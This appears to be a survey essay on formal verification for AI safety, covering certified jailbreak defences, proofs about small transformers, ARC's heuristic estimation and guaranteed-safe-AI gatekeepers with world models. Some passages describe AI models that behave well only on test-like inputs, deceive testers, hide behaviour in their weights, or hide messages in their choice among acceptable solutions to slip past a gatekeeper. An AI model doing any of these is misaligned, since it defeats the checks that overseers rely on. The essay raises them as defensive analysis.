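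**SmoothLLM** makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers show a successful jailbreak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) certifies the defence by calculating the probability that at least half of the altered copies defeat the attack. If each copy has an 80% chance of doing so, the defence works 98.8% of the time with 11 copies. If each has a 40% chance, it works only 25% of the time, which is worse than using one copy.

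The certificate's value of α depends on the assumption that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from experiments with two known kinds of attack. This makes the figure more realistic for those attacks, but a new attack designed against SmoothLLM may not satisfy the assumption.

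Both defences treat the model as a black box, so they work on models of any size. A third group of researchers has tried to verify the transformer itself. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies this approach to BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million. For GPT-2, the aim was to show that small changes to the numbers that represent the text inside the model don't change the predicted next token. The method verified this for 20 of 50 samples with changes of size 0.002.

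The bounds in that work depend on a safety multiplier that the researchers set by experiment. When they doubled the calculated value, they found no false results in 450 checks on the two models. A multiplier of 1.5 would have raised the 40% to 54%, but it took doubling to eliminate the false results. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than a proof, and the checks aren't an independent test of the multiplier because the researchers used them to choose it.

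The 2026 competition included a much smaller language task. Its networks, with about 4,000 parameters each, sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise medical questions put to a chatbot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The task's designers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that the network gives every point in the box the right class. Two tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a box can contain points that match no real sentence, and rewordings that nobody generated may lie outside it.

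### How far the proofs scale

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled every problem on VGG-16 but left 77 of 200 undecided on vision transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel change, which keeps most neurons' states fixed. The transformer architecture also makes verification harder. A ReLU network becomes linear once a verifier has fixed which neurons are active, but attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and splitting the problem into cases does not make those products linear. Even the transformers in the competition were simplified, with two or three layers and an easier-to-verify form of normalisation.

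A model with a trillion parameters is about 8,000 times the size of GPT-2. The GPT-2 result covered one next-token prediction, and a 500-token answer requires 500 of them. The set of possible prompts is also far larger than the neighbourhood of one prompt. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that exact solvers and bound-based methods so far apply only to small networks, but predicts that progress with bounds will make it feasible to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. This is plausible for a narrow property, such as the stability of one prediction under tiny changes to the input. Nothing in the competition results suggests that verifying a rule about whole conversations will be feasible soon.

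### Stable behaviour can still be unsafe

A proof of local robustness shows only that a network's output stays the same under small changes to its input, so somebody still has to establish that the original output was acceptable. Suppose a verifier could handle a frontier model and proved that its answer to a certain prompt stays the same under every small change of wording. If that answer contains instructions for making a nerve agent, the proof shows only that the model also gives them after each of those changes.

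Safety sometimes requires a network's output to change when its input changes only slightly. "Can I take 2 of these tablets?" and "Can I take 20 of these tablets?" differ by one character, and a medical chatbot that answers both in the same way could kill someone. Similarly, an image classifier should change its answer if a small change to the image makes it show a different traffic sign. A useful specification has to separate changes that preserve meaning from changes that don't, which is much harder for text than for pixel brightness.

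The proofs also cover only the neighbourhoods of known inputs. An engineer could run the verifier on each new image from a self-driving car's camera, but the car would need the answer in a fraction of a second, and the result would not show whether the original label was right. Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, but succeeded only with small networks.

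Some specifications describe the required behaviour in physical terms. The properties for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, cover ranges of distances, angles and speeds, and some specify what the network must advise. The power grid problems require that a network's plan not break physical limits by more than a set tolerance when demand changes. Proofs of these properties are possible because the networks have few inputs and each input has a physical meaning, so engineers can say which outputs are acceptable. Even then, a proof that the network advises a strong right turn does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move.

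## Proofs and estimates that use the network's internal structure

Suppose someone wants to prove that a program correctly adds any two numbers of up to six digits. Trying every pair would take a trillion runs. But if the program works column by column and carries a 1 where necessary, as people do on paper, 200 checks are enough, because each column has 100 possible pairs of digits, with or without a carry. The shorter proof also requires showing that the program applies the same steps to every column.

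Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN split a problem into cases in much the same way whatever the network has learned to do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights which method it uses. If they succeed, a proof that relies on this method might cover a large class of inputs at once.

### A network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a task small enough for them to check every answer. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

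The researchers studied one network closely and then confirmed that the others use the same method:

1. The network pays more attention to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4.
2. It copies the numbers into its output in proportion to the attention they receive, and the one with the highest score wins.

For the input 19, 19, 19, 20, the number 20 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 19, or about 53% of the total. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed its effect on attention, accuracy changed by at most 0.01 percentage points. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

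### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Each proof gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. Subtracting that bound from 100% gives ε, and δ is zero.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but ignores everything the researchers learned about the method.

A "cubic" proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 50, 12, 31, 40, the simpler inputs include 50, 12, 12, 40 and 50, 31, 31, 40. Because attention works by averaging, the researchers could prove that if the network outputs 50 for the simpler inputs, it must also output 50 for the original. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of its fourth power. However, the proof has to count the original input as a failure whenever one of the simpler inputs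 fails, even if the network gets the original right.

"Sub-cubic" proofs go further by using the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group all third numbers that are far enough below the largest and assume the worst one in the group, which leaves only pairs of numbers to check.

The researchers built 102 proof strategies. These are the averages for some of them over the 151 networks, with costs rounded to a power of two:

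| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified matrices | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging trick excludes combinations that can't occur. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, and both depend on the largest number. If that number is odd, the first part is 10 and the second lies between −11 and −9. If it is even, the first part is 0 and the second lies between −1 and 1. The sum is never below −1. But taking the minimum of each part separately gives 0 − 11 = −11, which combines the even case with the odd one. The trick moves the average of the second part (−10 or 0) into the first part. The first part is then always 0 and the remainder is at least −1, so the bound is exact.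 Interval arithmetic also combines values that can't occur together. In these networks, correcting this doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

The sub-cubic proofs save little computation over the cubic one at this vocabulary size, but the difference grows quickly with the vocabulary. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token inputs, 130 trillion triples and 2.5 billion pairs.

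Testing gives a much lower ceiling on the overall failure rate of these networks than the cubic proof does. A sample of 3,000 random inputs would typically contain two or three failures, and even three would support a ceiling of 0.26% with 95% confidence, compared with 4.7% from the proof. However, the proof also identifies particular inputs on which the network cannot fail, so its guarantee holds for those inputs even if an attacker chooses among them.

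### Small errors that add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, which are tables of numbers. The strongest pattern in the product, in which larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Extracting the main pattern from each matrix and multiplying only those patterns would take less work than calculating the full product.

This leaves a small remainder in each matrix. Gross and colleagues had no short argument for how the remainders interact, so the proof had to allow for the worst possible interaction. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee vacuous.

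This matters more for deep networks, as a simplified calculation shows. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10 but can reach 100. If every layer adds up its errors this way, the worst case is ten times the typical case after one layer and ten billion times after ten.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability alone would not produce short worst-case proofs for deep networks. Their networks also lacked the feed-forward layers and normalisation that ordinary language models have. They did repeat the exercise on another 604 networks, varying how many numbers each network had to compare.

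The method can also test whether an explanation of a network is correct, because a wrong or incomplete explanation gives a loose bound or requires a long proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this use, and credits papers led by Wu (2024) and Jaburi (2025) with developing the method further. Gross and colleagues found some support for the link between explanations and bounds among proofs that keep only the main attention pattern. The more completely that pattern described a network's attention, the tighter the bound tended to be. For one type of proof, this accounted for about 40% of the variation between networks.

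### Presuming independence

One way to avoid the worst case is to not require a proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) studied "heuristic arguments", which treat two quantities as independent until somebody finds a reason they are not. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, has worked on this idea ever since.

A small example is a network whose input is the rolls of a red, a white and a blue die. Neuron A fires if the red and white dice total at least 11, and neuron B fires if the white and blue dice total at least 11. The network gives a harmful output only if both neurons fire.

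Three of the 36 combinations of two dice add up to at least 11, so each neuron fires with probability 1/12. If we presume the neurons fire independently, the estimated probability that both fire is 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144, or about 0.7%.

Looking at the weights then reveals that both neurons use the white die. The estimate has to consider its values separately:

- If white is 6 (probability 1/6), red and blue each need at least a 5. The probability is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
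- If white is 5 (probability 1/6), red and blue each need a 6. The probability is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.
- If white is lower, neither neuron can fire.

The new estimate is 1/6 × (1/9 + 1/36) = 5/216, or 2.3%, more than three times the old one. It still relies on the red and blue dice being independent. With fair dice they are, so 2.3% is exact. If those two were glued together, the estimate would need another correction.

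For rare events, estimates that use a network's internal structure could require far fewer runs than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about three million. However, the estimate can be far too low if the conditions are not actually independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

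A heuristic estimate therefore does not give an upper bound ε. It can be too low as easily as too high, and a previously unnoticed connection can change it completely. But the estimator does not have to rule out every way small errors might add up. It can assume that they mostly cancel, which is the step that Gross and colleagues could not prove.

Nobody has written down a full set of rules for such arguments. Christiano and his co-authors listed properties that a good estimator should have, but left finding one with all of them as an open problem. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, if it can predict that its estimates tend to be too low, it should already have raised them.

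ARC also insists that an estimator must never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones, because a model might behave well on exactly the inputs that look like tests. Suppose an initial argument suggests that a network's output averages 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. A statistician would conclude that the average is near 1. ARC's estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as 0, so its estimate would hardly move, which seems unreasonable for an ordinary program. If the network does output 1 everywhere, somebody has to find out why and give the estimator that explanation.

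### Comparison with sampling at equal cost

In 2025 ARC adopted the "matching sampling principle" as a way to judge its estimates. The principle is a conjecture that, for any type of network, some estimator that works from the weights is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator may also receive an explanation of the particular network as input. ARC expects that an estimator able to match sampling in general would do far better on highly structured networks.

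This work began with mathematical problems that involve no training, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports methods that roughly match or outperform sampling on several of these problems. The methods remain further behind sampling on the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers.

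The strongest result so far concerns networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output without running it on a single input. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of neurons in layers, without attention. Their method, cumulant propagation, works as follows:

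1. Describe the inputs by summary statistics. Here each input follows an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Calculate from the weights what the statistics of the next layer will be. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after the ReLU is about 0.40.
3. Keep the means, the covariances (which measure how pairs of neurons vary together) and, if the budget allows, higher-order statistics that describe departures from a bell curve. Drop the rest.
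4. Repeat for each layer and read off the mean of the output.

Step 3 is where the presumption of independence comes in, because dropping a statistic amounts to presuming that the neurons have no such connection.

The researchers compared the method with sampling on networks with 256 neurons per layer, allowing both the same number of arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers also proved that, for any fixed depth, a version of the method beats sampling once the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, although the experiments mostly used ReLU.

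Cumulant propagation did especially well on rare events. The researchers used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples would take. At that budget, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, or around two in a million. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

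These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers have not optimised the code. That looks fixable, but the dependence on depth is more serious, and the centre has made it the subject of a public contest. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), contestants since June have had to estimate the outputs of random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, competing for a share of more than $150,000 over the whole contest. The permitted computation is enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of each network.

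### From random networks to trained ones

The method works on networks with random weights because the statistics it drops are small. Networks used in practice are trained, and training can make particular high-order statistics large. The Alignment Research Center hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which of these statistics to track, and to update that advice at every training step. It describes random networks as the base case of a proof by induction and trained networks as the much harder inductive step.

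Its own attempts on trained networks show how much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. The centre has spent most of its time on those that read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest:

| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far cheaper than sampling |
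| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

For the smallest network, a few calculations gave an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. For the largest, the researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, approximately stores the largest number seen up to the step before last. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the small errors in each approximation accumulate. ARC says an estimate matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

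Gross and colleagues got a useful bound for a network with 8,300 parameters while ARC is stuck at 432, mainly because ARC has set itself a far stricter standard. The bound from the cubic proof is 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy, whereas an estimate from 3,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.05 points.

### Whether large models have a short explanation

A large model may have no short explanation. Its weights could contain millions of exceptions and half-learned rules that no theory summarises, and the 432-parameter network suggests that even very small models can have this problem.

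The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that the explanation can be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a person, because a program will read it. For a model with a trillion parameters, such an explanation would be immense, but still tiny compared with the number of possible prompts. ARC also conjectures that a program could build the explanation during training, at a cost similar to that of the training itself. It would consider doubling the total cost well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

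This answers the objection about length, but people judging the resulting figure could not check the explanation by reading it. ARC does not require the estimator to check it either, and would rely instead on a theorem that the whole procedure is accurate on average over training runs. No such theorem exists for a realistic network, and even with one, the procedure could still be inaccurate on some training runs.

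The objection also has a cryptographic version. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so thoroughly that studying the code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. If a model's weights hid a dangerous behaviour in this way, no feasible analysis of the finished weights would find it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, accepts this and therefore proposes watching training from the start and recording each piece of structure as it forms. Watching training would not help an outside assessor who receives only the finished model.

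The same researcher acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify structure and pass it to an estimator. He writes that good toy examples would be "a huge win" and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Cumulant propagation also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the prompts people send to a chatbot. The researcher would estimate this description from samples of real prompts, on the grounds that training may have shaped the model to deceive its testers but the prompts had no such influence on them. This is reasonable for prompts from ordinary users but not for those from attackers.

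## Checking an AI system's actions against a model of the world

Nobody can prove much about the weights of a frontier model, but a safety guarantee can cover the AI system's actions instead. A component called a gatekeeper checks each action the system proposes and allows it only if it provably meets the specification. The system itself can be arbitrarily large and opaque.

The design relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. A computer may need hours to find a timetable that gets 500 trains through a junction, but it can check a finished timetable just by looking for clashes.

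### How a gatekeeper works

Suppose an AI system drives a cart around a warehouse. Engineers write a specification, such as never hitting a person while moving, and a world model that describes how the cart brakes and how fast people walk. The system then works as follows:

1. The AI proposes an action, such as driving on at three metres a second for one more second, along with a proof that the action meets the specification relative to the world model.
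2. A small checker goes through the proof line by line. If every step is valid, the cart carries out the action. If not, the gatekeeper blocks it.
3. While the cart moves, a monitor compares its sensor readings with the model's predictions.
4. If the readings depart from the model, or no valid proof arrives in time, a simple backup controller stops the cart.

The proof in step 1 could be short. If the cart brakes at two metres per second squared, it needs 1.5 seconds and 2.25 metres to stop. If it drives for one more second and then makes an emergency stop, it therefore travels 5.25 metres. In those 2.5 seconds, a person walking towards it at the model's top speed of two metres a second covers five metres. The action is safe if nobody is within 10.25 metres ahead of the cart, whatever the AI's reason for proposing it.

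This proof shows only that the backup will still be able to stop the cart one second from now, which is much easier to prove than the safety of the cart's route for the whole day. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would itself be dangerous, so the backup has to suit the situation.

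According to the same paper, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof. People then don't need to understand the AI or even the proof, but they must trust the checker, the specification, the world model and the hardware.

The idea builds on "proof-carrying code", which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending this to physical equipment, so that drones, laboratory machines and AI chips would not operate without a valid proof.

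### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Panel of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models people have made | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standardised tests |
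| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures, guided by the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules made of AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
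| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7 with a known limit on what a finite run leaves unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the failure probability, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

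The top level for world models uses no model, because some rules don't need one. For example, a proof that a program never reads outside its own memory can hold whatever happens in the world.

A high level on one of the three scales does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model yields a sound proof about a simulator that nobody understands. A system can also use world models of different levels for different parts of its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues would use the strictest models for sensors but accept weaker ones for social phenomena. They expect models that engineers write by hand, as for some aircraft controllers, to reach level 4 or 5. Probabilistic programs written by language models might reach level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them.

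"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above on its scale. For formal proofs, level 9 is enough, because people can rely on the checker instead of reading the proof.

### A certificate for a controller

The proof for the cart used worst-case figures, which often fail over longer periods because some sequence of bad luck always ends in an accident. Engineers can then look for a certificate that limits the probability of an accident. One kind is a function V that gives each state of the system a danger score and meets three conditions:

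- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, V rises by at most c on average in one step.

If such a function exists, then

> P(reaching an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ V(start) + cT

The derivation takes four steps:

1. Imagine that the system freezes as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. This doesn't change the probability of reaching one.
2. Each step adds at most c to the average of V, and a frozen system adds nothing. After T steps, the average is therefore at most V(start) + cT.
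3. Let p be the probability that the system has reached an unsafe state by then. V is at least 1 in those cases and at least 0 in all others, so its average is at least p.
4. Since p is no larger than the average, and the average is no larger than V(start) + cT, the bound follows.

If V(start) is 0.001, c is 10⁻⁶ and T is 1,000, the probability is at most 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

The cart can produce these numbers. Suppose it follows the centre line of an aisle and hits the shelves if it strays one metre to either side. At each step, the steering halves the cart's distance x from the line, and bumps in the floor add a random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of one millimetre. Let V be x², with x in metres. V is never negative, and it is at least 1 once the cart has hit the shelves. After one step, the average of x² is a quarter of its old value plus the variance of the error,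 0.001² = 10⁻⁶, so V rises by at most 10⁻⁶ per step on average. If the cart starts 3.2 centimetres off the line, V(start) is about 0.001, and the chance of hitting the shelves within 1,000 steps is at most about 0.2%.

The bound uses only the average and variance of the error, so it covers very different kinds of bumps. If the errors follow a bell curve, straying by a metre is practically impossible and the bound is extremely loose. But the same variance could come from a floor that is smooth except for a jolt of just over a metre about once in a million steps. The true probability of straying that far would then be about 0.1%, half the bound.

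The bound also depends on the variance being right. If somebody spills water and the standard deviation rises to one centimetre, c becomes 10⁻⁴ and the bound for 1,000 steps rises to about 10%.

### Certificates that a neural network learns

An engineer can guess that x² will work as V for a cart that halves its error at each step. Guessing is usually hopeless when a neural network controls a complicated machine, so researchers train a second network to serve as V.

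*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) did this for tasks in which a system has to reach a target without entering an unsafe region. Its certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least λ in the unsafe region, where λ is greater than 1. Until the system reaches the target or the unsafe region, the certificate has to fall on average by at least a fixed amount at every step. Its average therefore never exceeds 1, and the same argument as before limits the probability of entering the unsafe region to 1/λ. If λ is 1,000, that probability is at most 0.1%, however long the system runs.

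Because V can't become negative, its steady fall also means that the system must eventually reach either the target or the unsafe region. If V starts at 1 and falls by at least 0.01 per step on average, this takes at most 100 steps on average.

The researchers tested the method on three control tasks with random disturbances. It can train a controller from scratch, check an existing one, or adjust one that fails the check.

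Longer tasks are harder because the bounds for their stages add up. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues split an instruction such as "go to A or B, then to C, and never enter D" into a graph of smaller tasks. Each connection in the graph gets its own controller and certificate, and the method trains only the controllers it needs. They also proved that such certificates imply a tighter bound than the 2022 paper showed, which helps when there are many stages. They tested a prototype in a simulated nine-room environment with random disturbances.

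These demonstrations are small compared with a power grid or a robot among people, and checking the certificate is part of what makes larger systems difficult. Training can make V meet its conditions at the states used in training, but the guarantee requires them to hold at every state. One solution is to check a fine grid of states and use a limit on how quickly V and the system can change to cover the gaps. With 100 values per dimension, a system described by two numbers needs 10,000 grid points, and a drone described by twelve numbers for its position, orientation and rates of movement needs 10²⁴. Ammann is right that checking a certificate takes far less computation than finding one, but for a system with many dimensions, the check alone may require more computation than is practical.

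The method also assumes that the engineer knows the system's equations and the distribution of the disturbances. But it can support claims about whether a system will avoid the unsafe region forever, which testing cannot establish because every test has to end.

### What verified software has achieved

Proofs have worked best for software, where the world model can be little more than a description of how the computer executes instructions. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can do). Its developers wrote machine-checked proofs of its properties alongside the code.

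HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested verified components, including seL4, on real systems. Ammann reports that they held up under sustained attack by red teams (skilled people asked to break in), including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. This is useful evidence because the attackers could also look for weaknesses that the proofs didn't cover.

Such proofs have taken a lot of work. Tegmark and Omohundro write that seL4 took "gargantuan effort", and Ammann says that the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

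Even a correct proof about software covers only part of a machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Before the *Perseverance* rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to look for errors in the design of its landing computer, but by one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Eliminating every bug would leave the other four-fifths, which includes risks such as a defective transistor or a problem with the landing itself.

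### AI systems that write proofs and code

AI could make verified software much cheaper, and it wouldn't have to be trustworthy, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They would leave the specification to people, with AI helping them notice omissions.

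AI systems have quickly become better at proving theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro report that one system proved 56.5% of the theorems in the MetaMath collection in 2020, and another proved 82.6% in 2022. On miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in formal language, the success rate of AI provers rose from 26% to 63% in about the year to early 2025. Ammann also cites a *Nature* paper from November 2025 on olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning.

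In these tests, somebody has already stated precisely what the AI should prove. Verifying a large program also requires a good specification and thousands of intermediate results that fit together, so a success rate on competition problems is little help in estimating how much it would cost to verify an operating system.

AI systems have also become much better at writing ordinary software. In one test that Ammann cites, Epoch AI's MirrorCode, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. MirrorCode measures how well AI writes code, not whether it can prove the code correct, and Ammann judged in May 2026 that verification had not kept pace. Vibecheck shows that AI can help produce a strong neural network verifier quickly, but producing a verifier that is itself proved correct is harder.

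Ammann wants to redesign proof infrastructure, which was built for human users, so that many AI agents can work on the same database at once. The database could require a valid proof before accepting an entry. If this works, the remaining errors will mostly be in the specifications and assumptions. An AI could prove in seconds that a program meets a faulty specification, such as the one GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists.

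### Whether a sound world model can be useful

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds were prominent critics of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, and Nora Ammann and Steve Omohundro defended it. The two sides disagree less than it might seem. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. The defenders largely agree, so they want to verify a model's proposed actions rather than the model itself.

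Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model replaces one problem with another, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and argues that the time would be better spent directly working out what could go wrong and why. Other critics point out that no self-driving car comes with a formal guarantee that it won't crash, even though companies have invested heavily in these cars and lives depend on them. Companies would probably already offer such guarantees if they were practical.

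The defenders reply that a world model has to be sound but not exact, which means it can include behaviour that would never occur as long as it leaves out none that could. To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible behaviour without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for all of it. In the warehouse model, for example, people can walk in any direction at up to two metres a second.

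But a more cautious model permits fewer actions. If the engineers raise the limit to four metres a second to include people who run, the cart needs 15.25 metres of clear aisle instead of 10.25. In a busy warehouse it might hardly move. Whether a model can be both sound and useful therefore depends on the surroundings, which engineers can often change. If they put a fence along the aisle, the model no longer needs to include people. This supports Omohundro's point that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify arbitrary ones.

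A guarantee still needs a monitor and a backup, which critics have questioned, because it depends on a world model that may be wrong. The monitor can reveal errors in the model, but only those that show up before they cause harm. It would soon detect a wet floor that made the cart's steering errors ten times larger. But if metre-long jolts occurred once in 10,000 steps instead of once in a million, the monitor could not detect the difference until a jolt had already thrown the cart into the shelves. By the rule of three, supporting the one-in-a-million figure would take about three million steps without a jolt, so a proof that relies on the probability of a rare event is subject to the limits of testing.

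Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can then challenge the two-metre limit or ask for the evidence behind the one-in-a-million figure. This is better than relying on a developer's unstated assumptions, but it answers only part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because somebody still has to supply the evidence.

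### Language and human psychology

Listing everything a person might do fails when the AI's action is a message, because a reader might respond to almost any sentence by doing something dangerous. If the world model includes every possible response, the gatekeeper has to block every message. To exclude some responses, the engineers would need a reliable theory of how people react to text, which nobody has.

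Misinformation is as hard to specify as harmful advice, because even a genuine photograph with the wrong caption can mislead people.

The defenders concede most of this. They don't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. They recommend it for areas such as power grids and supply chains, where the relevant science is well understood.

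However, proponents also intend this approach for AI systems that might be able to manipulate people, so critics have asked how anyone could write a specification against manipulation. Proponents respond that they would keep such a system from talking to people. It would instead receive a formal problem and return a solution with a proof.

Even a solution can contain a hidden message. Suppose a delivery problem has 1,024 equally acceptable schedules. By choosing among them, the AI can send ten bits of information with each schedule it produces, or about 200 words of text over 1,000 schedules. The defenders therefore suggest also requiring a proof that only one solution meets the requirements, for example because the schedule must be the cheapest and there is a fixed rule for breaking ties. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Proving uniqueness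 may be much harder than proving that a schedule works, so a weaker version would only limit how many solutions the AI can choose from.

This approach is a coherent way to handle a dangerous system, but it rules out most of what people use language models for. An AI could still plan deliveries or design a circuit, but not advise a patient or teach a class.

### The DNA synthesis example

Much of the argument has been about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that such machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". This was one of several barriers they described against a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Dalrymple and colleagues later gave the example of a system that verifies that each sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

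Hatfield-Dodds reads the 2023 proposal as calling for a proof that a sequence is safe for humans, and says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Researchers don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and the proof would also require quantum chemistry.

Other critics have compared the task with what the best simulations can do. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm.

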